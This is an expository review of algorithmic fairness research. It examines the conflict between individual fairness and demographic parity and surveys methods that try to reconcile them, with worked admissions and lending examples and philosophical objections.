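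*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) shows that, for two groups, the best compromise depends on how one measures the remaining difference. Everyone in the college's group A is the same 100 points behind, so the choice of measure does not affect the form of the correction there. But suppose one of two equally large groups is 70 points behind in the lower half of the ranking and 10 points behind in the upper half, and the decision-maker will tolerate a gap of 25 points.

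| What the decision-maker limits to 25 points | Gap left in the lower half | Gap left in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original scores) | 70 | 10 |
| The average gap | 50 | 0 |
| The root-mean-square gap | 35 | 5 |
| The largest gap | 25 | 10 |

A limit on the average gap reduces each gap by 20 points, or to zero if it is smaller than that. A limit on the root-mean-square gap (W₂) halves both gaps. A limit on the largest gap cuts the wide one to 25 points and leaves the narrow one unchanged. The three limits differ in strictness and in who receives the correction. Low scorers in the disadvantaged group do worst when the decision-maker limits only the average gap.

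With more than two groups, Wang and colleagues limit the distance between each pair of groups, whereas Xu and Strohmer average the distance over pairs. An average can look acceptable even when one small group remains far from the others.

Sometimes both requirements can hold only if parity is approximate. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies individually fair rules for applicants who change their features to get a better decision. Requiring exact parity as well can leave the problem with no solution, so the paper instead sets an adjustable limit on the difference in selection rates.

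### A looser version of individual fairness

As the previous section showed, both full and partial corrections break the Lipschitz condition if the original scores depend on group. This is true even when the groups are almost the same. Suppose B's scores were one point higher than A's. The earthmover distance would be 0.0025, and every rule that met the strict condition would keep the two groups' selection rates within a quarter of a percentage point of each other. But the full correction would still break the condition, because it would change a score of 1400 to 1400.5 in group A and to 1399.5 in group B.

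Xu and Strohmer therefore turn to a looser definition with two tolerances, ε and δ. If two people's original scores are less than ε apart, their corrected scores must be less than δ apart, whatever groups they belong to. Let m be the furthest that the full correction moves anyone's score. Two people who start within ε of each other, and who each move by at most m, end within ε + 2m. Full parity is therefore compatible with the looser definition whenever

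δ ≥ ε + 2m.

In the college example, m is 50, so δ has to exceed ε by at least 100 points. An applicant from A with 1500 and one from B with 1400 start 100 points apart and finish 200 apart, at 1550 and 1350. Xu and Strohmer show that no weaker requirement works in general. Their counterexample uses two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and different averages. The best correction there is a plain shift, as in the college example.

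With a smaller δ, part of the frontier remains available. A partial correction moves nobody by more than t × m, so it is certain to comply if

t ≤ (δ − ε) / 2m.

If the college set δ at 30 points more than ε, it could close 30% of the original 100-point gap between the groups by raising A's scores by 15 points and lowering B's by 15. If δ equalled ε, the formula would guarantee compliance only for the original scores. Like the result about the Lipschitz condition, this one assumes a correction that works for every possible score in every group. Because the guarantee is based on the worst case, a correction that goes further may still comply.

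### What the looser definition gives up

The new definition reconciles the two requirements by allowing people with identical features to receive different scores because they belong to different groups. Xu and Strohmer acknowledge this and consider it faithful to the idea behind *Fairness Through Awareness*, which they read as using knowledge of group membership to reduce unfairness. But the man who lost an interview in Binns's example objected to this kind of treatment. Under the looser definition, he has no grounds for complaint as long as his corrected score is within δ of the scores of women with similar qualifications.

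Whether both requirements can hold depends largely on the size of δ, which mathematics cannot determine. A decision-maker can always make full parity compatible with individual fairness by setting δ high enough. But someone who believes that equal qualifications should lead to equal results regardless of group would want δ to approach zero as two people's qualifications converge. For that person, the conflict is as great as before.

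A small δ may also be less reassuring than it looks. It limits differences between scores, but a cut-off can turn a tiny difference into opposite decisions. Suppose the college made only 1% of the full correction, adding half a point to A's scores and taking half a point from B's. An applicant from A and one from B who had both scored 1400 would then be one point apart. A cut-off at 1400 would admit all 20 of these applicants from A and refuse all 30 from B, the same outcome as under full parity. The effect is so extreme because the college's scores come in steps of 100, but any cut-off can separate people whose scores are close together.

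### The law school and crime data

Xu and Strohmer applied their formulas to two standard datasets. The first covers 20,454 law school students, grouped as white and non-white, and the models predict their grade average. The second covers 1,994 communities in the United States, and the models predict the number of crimes per 100,000 residents. Here the "individuals" are communities, grouped by whether more than 30% of their residents are African American. In a further test on the crime data, the models predict 11 quantities at once, including house prices and rents. Xu and Strohmer tried linear regression and a small neural network in each case.

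They set δ − ε to 30%, 60% and 90% of 2m, so the guaranteed part of the frontier was its first 30%, 60% and 90%. The formula gives these percentages for any data, so the values of m are more informative. On the crime data, m was 1.045 for linear regression and 1.385 for the neural network, in the units of the models' predictions. To guarantee full parity, δ would have to exceed ε by 2.09 for the regression and 2.77 for the network. The models differed more in the test with 11 quantities, where m was 3.396 for the regression and 5.765 for the network.

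These values are cautious estimates. Xu and Strohmer add the largest shift in a group's average to the largest possible stretching of the scores, which they calculate from the most extreme prediction in the sample. For linear regression on the law school data, this gives m = 0.959. The paper also reports an overall change of 0.0739, which it defines as a mean square but then uses as the square root of one. The typical student's prediction therefore moves by about 0.27 if the figure is a mean square, or 0.07 if it is already the root. The worst-case figure is at least three times as large, so more of the frontier may satisfy the looser definition in practice than the formula guarantees. The estimate could also be too low if a later student had a more extreme prediction than anyone in the sample, and Xu and Strohmer advise deriving the range of predictions from the application.

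All of this measures similarity by the model's original scores. Students are more likely to compare records, and a guarantee based on records also requires the original model to give similar scores to similar records. The law school linear regression has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1265, so students whose records are a distance ε apart get original predictions at most 0.1265 × ε apart. Correcting 30% of the way can widen that gap by up to 0.3 × 2 × 0.959, or about 0.575. The guarantee therefore allows two students with identical records but different races to receive predicted grades up to 0.575 apart, or 1.918 apart with the full correction.

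## Methods that combine the two, and what they give up

One way to combine parity with similar treatment is to correct a finished model's scores. Researchers have also built both requirements into the decision rule, the data or the training. Most of these methods keep similar treatment within each group but relax it between groups.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues proposed a combined method, which they called fair affirmative action, in the paper that introduced individual fairness. The method requires parity between a protected group and everyone else, but keeps the Lipschitz condition only for pairs of people from the same group. They considered this consistent with the idea of preferential treatment, and added that it makes sense where distances between the groups are less reliable than distances within them.

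The method needs a list of people with their groups, a similarity metric and the decision-maker's loss function. It has four steps:

1. Match each member of the protected group to members of the other group. A match can be a lottery over several people. The lotteries must together cover the other group evenly, and similar members of the protected group must have similar lotteries. Among the matchings that meet these conditions, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their matches.
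2. Add each protected person's losses to those of their matches, so that a decision about someone in the other group also counts as a decision about the protected people they stand for.
3. Find the rule with the lowest total loss for the other group alone, subject to the Lipschitz condition.
4. Give each member of the protected group the chances that their match has, averaged over the lottery.

In the lender example, the lower credit cluster contains 90 of the 100 people in the minority but only 90 of the 900 in the majority. The matching with the smallest total distance pairs the ten minority members in the higher cluster with majority members in the same cluster. The lower cluster contains only a tenth of the majority, so it can provide matches for only a tenth of the minority, or 10 of the remaining 90 people. Each of those 90 therefore has a 1/9 chance of a lower-cluster match and an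 8/9 chance of a higher-cluster one. Suppose the lender then shows the better advertisement to the majority's higher cluster and the worse one to its lower cluster.

| Chance of seeing the better advertisement | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Lower credit cluster | 8/9 | 0 |
| Higher credit cluster | 1 | 1 |
| Whole group | 90% | 90% |

Parity holds exactly, and the lender no longer has to treat everyone alike. However, 80 people from the minority's lower cluster can expect to see the better offer, while none of the 90 majority members in the same cluster will.

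Dwork and colleagues limit this kind of violation on average. Each minority member's excess is the largest amount by which their treatment violates the Lipschitz condition against any majority member. The average excess is at most the average distance between minority members and their matches, because a minority member x is treated the same as their match z, and z's treatment satisfies the condition against every majority member y. By the triangle inequality, d(z, y) ≤ d(x, y) + d(x, z), so x's excess is at most d(x, z). In the lender's case, the excess is 8/9 for 90 people and 0 for ten, which averages 0.8. This equals the earthmover distance between the groups, so the limit can't be tightened in general.

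The average distance between matched people is sometimes greater than the earthmover distance, because similar people need similar lotteries. In the college example, pairing applicants by rank gives an average distance of 0.25, but applicants with scores of 1500 and 1400, who are only 0.25 apart, get entirely different matches. Making the lotteries overlap enough to satisfy the condition raises the average distance to about 0.27.

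Without the matching, a hostile lender could satisfy both parity and the condition within each group while showing the better offer to the 90 minority members with lower credit scores and withholding it from the ten with higher scores. It could later cite the defaults. The matching prevents this because it ties the ten to creditworthy members of the majority before the lender chooses anything. Dwork and colleagues also describe a version that leaves the minority out of the loss function, so the lender has no say in how to treat them. They suggest it for a lender that knows little about the minority or has discriminated against it.

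### Learned prototypes

Two obstacles stood in the way of using this framework, according to Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. Somebody has to supply the metric, and the result covers only the people on the original list, with no rule for a new applicant. Their own method starts from features, group labels and past outcomes, and learns a small set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as people's records. It assigns a person x to prototype k with probability

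P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

where v_k is the prototype's position, so nearer prototypes get higher probabilities. Each prototype also has a chance w_k of the favourable decision. A person's prediction is the average of these chances, weighted by the person's probabilities.

Training adjusts the positions, the chances and the importance of each feature in the distance d to minimise

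A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y.

L_z adds up the differences between the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to each prototype. L_x measures how badly the prototypes reproduce the original records, and L_y measures the prediction error. The designer sets the three weights A.

When L_z is zero, both groups have the same average prediction. For example, if two prototypes have predictions of 0.8 and 0.3, and each group's members are assigned to them with average probabilities of 40% and 60%, both groups average 0.5. But if the decision-maker then applies a cut-off, the groups can still be selected at different rates. Suppose that, with different prototypes, 90% of one group have predictions of 0.54 and the rest 0.14, while the other group splits evenly between 0.6 and 0.4. Both averages are 0.5, but a cut-off at 0.5 selects 90% of the first group and 50% of the second.

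The formula for P changes smoothly, so people in the same group with nearly identical records get nearly identical predictions. However, there is no Lipschitz guarantee, because training can increase a feature's importance without limit, which makes P change more steeply. Zemel and colleagues instead measured consistency by comparing each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours. They reported good results compared with earlier methods on three datasets.

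They also let the importance of features differ by group. High grades in economics may predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sport may predict it in another. This deals with the case of the talented engineers and financiers, but two people from different groups with identical records can then get different predictions.

Another idea was for an impartial body to convert people's records into prototype probabilities and show firms only those. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) cautions that the benefit depends on how thoroughly the conversion removes the link with the protected characteristic, which makes certification hard for auditors and regulators.

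### A dial between the original scores and parity

In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) let decision-makers choose a single parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Their method takes any model's scores and moves each one a fraction θ of the way to its fully corrected value at the barycenter. The formula is the same as Xu and Strohmer's partial correction, with θ in place of t.

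Fair affirmative action moves one group to the other's distribution, whereas the barycenter method moves both groups to a distribution between the two. In the college example, raising everyone in A by 100 points would give an average squared change of 5,000, while raising A by 50 and lowering B by 50 would give 2,500.

Zehlike and colleagues prove that, among all corrections that reach full parity, theirs minimises what they call the individual fairness error. This error is the squared change in the score gap between two people from the same group, averaged over all such pairs. In the college example it is zero for every θ, because everyone in a group moves by the same amount. The error therefore excludes the violation that full parity creates, a 100-point gap between two applicants from different groups whose original scores were equal.

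A decision-maker can choose θ to meet a numerical target such as the 80 percent rule, an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group selection rate. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with averages 100 points apart and a standard deviation of 100 points each. A lender that accepts the top 30% of all applicants accepts about 46% of one group and 14% of the other. To meet the target, it must narrow the gap between the averages to about 19 points, which requires a θ of about 0.81.

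θ can also differ between groups, for example to help people who belong to several disadvantaged groups more. But if a generally disadvantaged group happens to score unusually well, a high θ pulls its scores down towards the barycenter. Zehlike and colleagues therefore advise checking how each group performs before setting the dial. They also warn that the method works poorly for small groups, because the mathematics assumes continuous scores.

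### Repairing the data first

Feldman and colleagues had already proposed a similar correction for features in 2015. Their disparate impact remover shifts each group's values towards a common distribution before training, while keeping everyone's rank within their group. Zhou (2022) used this method in the Adult experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness*, and found that just deleting the protected attribute generally gave the highest individual fairness, and that further gains in group fairness usually reduced it. This is unsurprising if similarity depends only on the remaining features, because a model without the attribute must give the same prediction to people whose remaining features are identical.

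Zhou adjusted the groups' averages and spread independently in simulated data and found that differences in averages did more harm than differences in spread. Zhou then designed a method that narrows the gap between the groups' average feature values while monitoring individual fairness. In Zhou's tests it outperformed two established methods, reweighing and reject-option classification. Reweighing gives some people's records more influence in training. Reject-option classification leaves confident predictions unchanged and decides uncertain cases in favour of the disadvantaged group.

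### Training with two penalties

Most recent methods build both requirements into training. In the general form that Benítez-Peña and colleagues give, the program looks for the model with the lowest value of

prediction error + λ_GF × group penalty + λ_IF × individual penalty.

The group penalty might be the difference between two groups' average scores. The individual penalty might add up the differences between predictions for similar people, with more weight on more similar pairs. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes another common choice, which compares each person's result with the average among their nearest neighbours on the non-sensitive features. Some methods instead change only a person's recorded group and penalise any resulting change in the prediction.

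The college shows how the weights work. Let c be the share of the 100-point gap that a correction closes, and measure scores in hundreds of points. If the original scores are the best possible predictions, the correction adds 0.25c² to the squared error. Let the group penalty be the square of the remaining gap, (1 − c)², and the individual penalty the square of the gap it opens between two applicants with equal scores, c². The total is lowest when

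c = λ_GF / (λ_GF + λ_IF + 0.25).

| λ_GF | λ_IF | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 44% |
| 1 | 3 | 24% |
| 10 | 10 | 49% |

No finite weights close the whole gap, so this kind of training doesn't guarantee parity. It doesn't guarantee individual fairness either, since the average penalty over many pairs can be low even when the penalty for a few pairs is high. The effect of the weights also depends on the units. If the designer measured the individual penalty in tens of points instead of hundreds, it would be a hundred times as large, and setting both weights to 1 would close only 1% of the gap.

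Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that some settings improve both kinds of fairness. This can happen when the original model treats similar people inconsistently for reasons unrelated to their group, because reducing those inconsistencies doesn't work against parity.

### Replacing flat lotteries with rising ones

Random decisions can create unfairness between individuals even when the aim is equalised odds instead of parity. A single cut-off per group usually cannot achieve equalised odds, so Hardt and colleagues used two. The system refuses everyone below the lower cut-off and accepts everyone above the upper one. It decides at random for everyone in between, giving each the same chance of acceptance, so two people with the same score can get different decisions.

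Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined this solution on American credit scores from 2003. A white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance of a loan as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. One with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25. Black applicants between their group's two cut-offs had a 97.2% chance. Neither the 50% nor the 97.2% chance was available to anyone in the other group.

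In their alternative, the chance rises continuously from 0% at the lower cut-off to 100% at the upper one. For example, with cut-offs at 20 and 60 and an average chance of 50%, the simplest curve is a straight line. It gives an applicant with a score of 30 a 25% chance and one with a score of 50 a 75% chance, where the old rule gave both 50%. The average over the range of scores is still 50%, but applicants are not spread evenly over that range. Small and colleagues therefore search for new cut-offs and curves that together restore equalised odds.

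Across the four shapes of curve tested, no group's accuracy changed by more than 0.016 percentage points. All four met equalised odds almost exactly, but they differed in steepness, which the table gives as the largest increase in the chance of a loan per point of credit score.

| Shape of the curve | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.044 | 0.222 | 0.148 |
| Quadratic | 0.046 | 0.416 | 0.115 |
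| Cubic | 0.091 | 0.338 | 0.265 |
| Fourth-order | 0.027 | 0.092 | 0.064 |

Small and colleagues guarantee that this number is finite, but it can still be large. The chance for black applicants rises by up to about 42 percentage points per point of credit score with the quadratic curve, and by up to about 9 with the fourth-order curve.

Hispanic applicants gain nothing from the smoothing because their group keeps a single cut-off at 30, where their chance still jumps from 0 to 1. They also have no access to the intermediate chances available to the other groups, although Small and colleagues propose such access as a fairness requirement. The guarantee applies only within a group, because the method never counts two people of different races as similar.

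### An experiment from 2026

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* tests random cut-offs together with a limit on the difference in selection rates. The system draws each applicant's cut-off at random from a range. A cap on how tightly the cut-offs cluster makes the chance of success rise gradually with the applicant's score. The experiments compared this method with a fixed cut-off for each group, using 5,000 simulated applicants whose credit scores followed the distributions for black and white Americans, and 18,692 law school records for predicting who would pass the bar exam.

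The individual fairness ratio in the table is the difference between two people's predictions divided by the distance between those two people. The table gives the largest ratio for any pair, so lower is better.

| Data and rule | F1 score | Gap in selection rates | Individual fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, fixed cut-offs | 0.857 | 0.115 | 21.58 |
| Credit, random, gap limit 0.10 | 0.818 | 0.114 | 1.000 |
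| Credit, random, gap limit 0.04 | 0.756 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Law school, fixed cut-offs | 0.642 | 0.047 | 12.15 |
| Law school, random, gap limit 0.10 | 0.554 | 0.039 | 0.655 |
| Law school, random, gap limit 0.04 | 0.575 | 0.026 | 0.689 |

Random cut-offs lowered the ratio sharply on both datasets but also reduced accuracy. On the credit data, most of the loss in accuracy came from enforcing parity. With no limit on the gap in selection rates, randomising reduced the ratio from 4.421 to 0.100 and the F1 score only from 0.986 to 0.975, but the gap stayed at about 0.355. On the law school data, randomising alone reduced the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587 or lower.

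The paper concludes that its method improves both kinds of fairness at once. This is true on its own metric, but that metric includes race, coded as 0 or 1, so a black and a white applicant with the same credit score are a distance of 1 apart. A ratio of 1 would then allow one to be certain of a loan and the other of a refusal. The figures for fixed cut-offs are also unstable because they depend on the single worst pair. The 21.58, for example, has a margin of ±25.87.

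### The state of the evidence

The 2026 review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues covers only 16 works that deal explicitly with both kinds of fairness. About 60% of the methods act during training. Adult and German Credit each appear in nine of the 16 works, and COMPAS appears in eight. (The review's text gives about 20% for each dataset, which is roughly its share of all the dataset uses listed.) All three are tabular datasets of modest size, so the results may not carry over to images or text. Most of the methods also require every person's group to be known during training, and organisations often don't have that information.

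The review finds public code for 56% of the works. The true share is a little higher, because the review lists no code for Small and colleagues, whose paper links to a repository. Only one work systematically examines computing requirements alongside fairness and accuracy, although some methods take hours to run or involve training several models.

By the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, the parity gap that the Lipschitz condition permits grows with the distance between the groups. The review is therefore misleading when it suggests that individual fairness can bring about parity when the groups occupy well-separated regions of the feature space. Relying on the individual penalty to produce parity would work worst for well-separated groups such as the lender's.

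Many of the methods let the designer choose how much weight to give each requirement. The review finds little guidance on how to set these weights or align them with legal and social requirements.

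## Deciding which people count as similar

In the college example, parity conflicted with treating similar applicants similarly when similarity was measured by a raw metric, which compares recorded scores without adjustment. Suppose the college now concludes that applicants from group A would have scored 100 points higher with group B's schooling. It can switch to a group-adjusted metric, which adds 100 points to every group A score before comparing applicants.

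Both groups then have 10 people at 1600, 20 at 1500, 30 at 1400 and 40 at 1300. The distributions now match, so the earthmover distance falls from 0.25 to 0. By the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, any rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on this metric must select the same share of each group, however large the constant L. A single cut-off at 1500 on the adjusted scores fills the 60 places and admits the same people as the parity rule.

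| Pair of applicants | Raw distance | Adjusted distance | Chances under one rule for all | Chances under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with 1400, B with 1400 | 0 | 0.25 | 40% and 40% | 100% and 0% |
| A with 1400, B with 1500 | 0.25 | 0 | 40% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

On the raw metric, the pair in the top row was a problem for the parity rule. On the adjusted metric, the parity rule satisfies the relaxed Lipschitz condition with L = 4, while the common rule fails it for every L because of the pair in the bottom row. The college has changed only its view of which people are similar. Binns's argument that the conflict is only apparent starts from this point.

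The calculation doesn't determine how many points the college should add. The earthmover distance would be 0.125 with either 50 or 150 points, although group A would be ahead with 150.

Dwork and colleagues foresaw such adjustments. They mention that some American admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups. They explain that one philosophy behind affirmative action is that a metric may not reflect potential that people lacked the resources to develop. On this view, it is more appropriate to compare the strongest members of one group with the strongest members of the other. They turn this into the optimisation problem of finding a new metric that stays as close as possible to the old one while making the earthmover distance between the groups small.

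This procedure starts with parity as the goal and chooses a metric to achieve it. A college that chose 100 points this way could not then cite individual fairness as independent support for parity. For that, it would need separate evidence that the scores understate what applicants from A can do, and by how much.

### Where a metric can come from

Many organisations already use a metric without calling it one. Lenders compare people by credit score, and colleges combine grades with test results. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to set the metric, and the regulator could start from these measures.

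Where no metric exists, a panel of experts could judge how far apart two people are. Because experts are expensive, Dwork and colleagues ask, but don't answer, how few pairs the panel would have to judge before all the other distances could be estimated to within a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, the estimate for a true distance of 0.1 would fall between 0.05 and 0.2. They also suggest that software could learn the distances within the majority, where comparisons are easier, and people who know both groups could then match each member of the minority to a similar member of the majority.

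Other researchers have tried to do without experts. Zemel and colleagues learned the importance of each feature from data, and *iFair* (2018) also learns representative prototypes, which improves individual fairness but slightly reduces usefulness. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) object in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* that learning feature weights captures only a small part of the original idea, which was a society's judgement of who is alike for a task. Training data may have biased outcomes and missing features, so it can't supply that judgement.

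Lahoti and colleagues replace the numerical metric with a fairness graph, a network that links people who are equally deserving. They think it is much easier for a person to say that two candidates deserve similar treatment than to say how far apart they are. Their program gives each person a new set of features, chosen to keep people with similar records close together and to bring linked people close together. Any standard model can then learn from these features. Judges need to link only a sample of the people in the training data, and the program can compute a new applicant's features from an ordinary record.

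Some groups are hard to compare directly. For example, successful researchers in programming languages typically have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so a recruiter who compared raw counts would favour machine learning researchers. Lahoti and colleagues instead rank people within each group and count those in the same quantile as similar, such as the top tenth of each field. They expect prejudice about groups to affect these rankings less than it affects comparisons between groups.

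In the college example, this method would link the ten applicants from A with 1500 to the ten from B with 1600, and so on down the ranking. Treating linked people as identical would have the same effect as adding 100 points to the scores of applicants from A. The method therefore assumes that people with equal ranks within their groups have equal merit. That assumption may be sensible for citations, but the ranks are not evidence for it, because the links would be the same if one group were better prepared.

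### Asking people for comparisons

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) showed 43 undergraduates records of real criminal defendants from the COMPAS data. Each student saw 50 random pairs and judged whether the two people in each pair should be treated equally when predicting reoffending. One pair was a white man of 25 with six prior offences and a black man of 29 with ten. The students saw age, race, sex, criminal history and charge severity, but not whether the person had reoffended. They could ignore race, or give less weight to a black defendant's record if they thought the police had watched black neighbourhoods more closely.

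For each student, Jung and colleagues looked for the most accurate model that kept its predictions for the chosen pairs within a set tolerance. The answers did not have to be consistent with one another, because the researchers were not trying to build a metric. A metric that puts X and Y at distance 0, and Y and Z at distance 0, must also put X and Z at distance 0, whether or not the judges agree.

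Enforcing the students' views raised the error rate by widely varying amounts. The error rate was 32% without any fairness constraints and 50% in the worst case. Even among students who had chosen about 16 pairs each, it varied by nearly 8 percentage points at the same tolerance. Some students' constraints could be met only by mixing the best model with random guesses, while for others a slight increase in error made the model much fairer. Roughly a quarter of the 1,432 constraints accounted for all the difficulty of satisfying the whole group. Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions, because the students had no stake in the system. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a panel would agree on a single metric.

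Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a metric from triplet questions, in which experts judge whether person i is more similar to person j or to person k. In medicine, for example, an expert might say which of two chest X-rays is closer to a third in its evidence of pneumonia. This is often easier than putting a number on the similarity.

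The method assumes a Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)],

where x and y list two people's features and the matrix K determines how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. The group-adjusted metric in the college has this form if group membership is one of the features:

d = |(score₁ + 100a₁) − (score₂ + 100a₂)| / 400,

where a is 1 for applicants from A and 0 for those from B. If the college left group out of the records, the method could not learn this adjustment from scores alone, whatever the experts answered.

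Experts make mistakes, so Olson and colleagues describe their answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons:

P(the expert picks k) = exp(d(i, j)²) / [exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²)].

If j and k are equally far from i, the expert picks each 50% of the time. If the squared distance to j is 1 more than the squared distance to k, the expert picks k about 73% of the time, and if it is 3 more, about 95%.

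The algorithm first makes a rough estimate of all the distances, using a random walk that reaches distant pairs of people more often than close ones, and solves an eigenvector problem to find the K that fits these distances. It then improves K by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps that make the experts' answers more probable. The rough estimate matters because Olson and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges quickly when it starts close enough to the true K, but there is no such guarantee from an arbitrary starting point.

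Their main theorem limits the error in K, after T steps and with n people, to a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n.

Further steps quickly remove the first term. The second shrinks only with more people, and doubling n halves it. The theorem assumes that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the features meet some standard statistical conditions, and that the questions are a random sample of a fixed proportion of all possible triplets.

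In the experiments, Olson and colleagues generated a random true metric, simulated the experts' answers and trained a neural network to be individually fair under the metric they had learned. They then measured how much worse the network could perform on someone very close to a given person, as a ratio of the two errors, where a ratio near 1 is good. All the ratios were close to 1, and the results under the learned and true metrics differed by 0.14% to 0.60% across two artificial datasets and three real ones. The real datasets covered employment, credit card default and diabetes.

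The algorithm can recover a metric if one exists and the experts answer as the model assumes. But the experts were simulated and all shared one metric, which the students in the COMPAS study did not. With 120 people there are also about 1.7 million possible triplets, and the tests on artificial datasets used half of them, far more than a human panel could judge.

A good metric also can't make up for information missing from the records. Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation*, cite LinkedIn's finding that American women list 11% fewer skills on their profiles than men with similar jobs and experience. Adding a fixed credit to every woman's profile would help modest and boastful women equally. Du and colleagues instead built a system that asks each person a few questions from a fixed, human-written list and estimates whether the person has a given skill.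 They also required its errors to be almost unrelated to personality traits. They trained the system on people simulated by a language model, so it too needs testing on real applicants.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that individual fairness can't be the definition of fairness, or the only test of it, even with a carefully made similarity metric.

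Treating similar people similarly is not enough, because a system can treat everyone equally badly. In one of Fleisher's cases, a college's software recommends rejecting every applicant, including those who would do well. In another, developers start with fair scores for defendants' risk of reoffending, then raise every score by the same large amount. Both systems satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but the people affected can reasonably complain.

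One reply is that these people were treated unjustly but not unfairly. Jung and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. Fleisher doubts that injustice and unfairness separate so neatly, and adds that a notion of fairness that permitted such treatment would be less useful for making machine learning ethical. A more practical reply is that Dwork and colleagues combine the condition with the decision-maker's losses, and a college that wants good students loses by rejecting them all. This helps less with the risk scores, because a court may prefer to overestimate risk, but comparing the scores with actual reoffending rates would reveal the increase.

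Fleisher also worries that a metric learned from people's judgements may contain their prejudices. Averaging many judgements cancels out errors only if some are too high and others too low. Suppose 100 judges each misjudge an applicant by about 50 points. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be in either direction, the average will typically be wrong by about 5 points. If all of them underrate the applicant by 50 points because of her race, the average will still be 50 points too low. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes but has no term for a bias that all the experts share.

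Fleisher recommends checking such a metric against group fairness measures, which can reveal a bias that appears only across many decisions. A gap in selection rates gives the college a reason to review how the judges compared the groups, but it doesn't prove that the judges were biased. Outsiders can also run this check if the metric is public. Dwork and colleagues note that an auditor's metric may use information that the system doesn't have.

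The objection that bears most directly on the college is that someone has to make moral judgements before defining a metric. Fleisher compares two universities. One trains its software on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The software's preference for white applicants predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation, so its metric might place a black applicant with 1250 close to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can construct a metric on which it treats similar people similarly, so only a judgement about which uses of race are fair can distinguish the two.

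Philosophers have long complained that the principle of treating like cases alike also gives no guidance until someone decides which cases are alike. Fleisher applies this complaint to one of Dwork and colleagues' own suggestions, a system that finds similar heart patients so that doctors can consult earlier diagnoses. Such a system is unlikely to contain the moral judgements that a fairness metric needs.

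The best answer accepts the point and claims less for individual fairness. Once people have made their moral judgements, they can record them in a metric and use the Lipschitz condition to find where a system departs from them. Fleisher finds this reply promising. It works best when the metric is public. An admissions committee may never write down its judgements, but a college that publishes its 100-point adjustment gives critics a definite number to dispute, even though publishing it doesn't settle who is right.

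Fleisher also doubts that one number can always express how similar two people are. Suppose Bridget and Claire both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and gets 1320. The committee may reasonably remain undecided, even though Claire's application has clearly improved.

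Let Alice be the ideal applicant. Fleisher reasons that if the committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, they must be equally far from Alice, and that this must still be true after the new score:

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire at 1300) = d(Alice, Claire at 1320).

But Claire's improvement has brought her closer to Alice, so the last distance must also be smaller than the one before it. No set of numbers satisfies both requirements. According to Fleisher, the values behind the decision, such as intellectual achievement and community, have no common measure. Group fairness measures avoid this problem because they use only each person's group and result.

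A partial ranking that leaves some pairs undecided could replace the metric, but Fleisher notes that it would constrain decisions less because it wouldn't show how large the differences are. Indecision also may not imply equal distance. The committee might put Claire slightly closer to Alice than Bridget and still consider the difference too small to decide the matter. The committee also has to treat the two applicants somehow, and giving them similar chances would be workable even if nobody could say that their merits were equal. The objection is stronger against a metric that claims to measure merit exactly than against one that only limits how differently a college may treat people.

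### Using an individually fair rule against a group

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that when the groups' scores are distributed differently, someone can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still harm a chosen group.

The method takes a range of scores in which the target group is overrepresented, lowers every score in that range to the bottom of the range, and lowers all higher scores by the width of the range. Scores below the range stay the same. No two people's scores end up further apart than before, so if the old rule satisfied the Lipschitz condition, the new one does too.

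Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and each person's score is their chance of an interview. The distance between two people is the difference between their original scores. The employer treats all scores from 0.4 to 0.5 as the same.

| Original chance | Women | Men | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 60 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.1 |
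| Expected interviews before | 42 | 42 | |
| Expected interviews after | 35 | 38 | |

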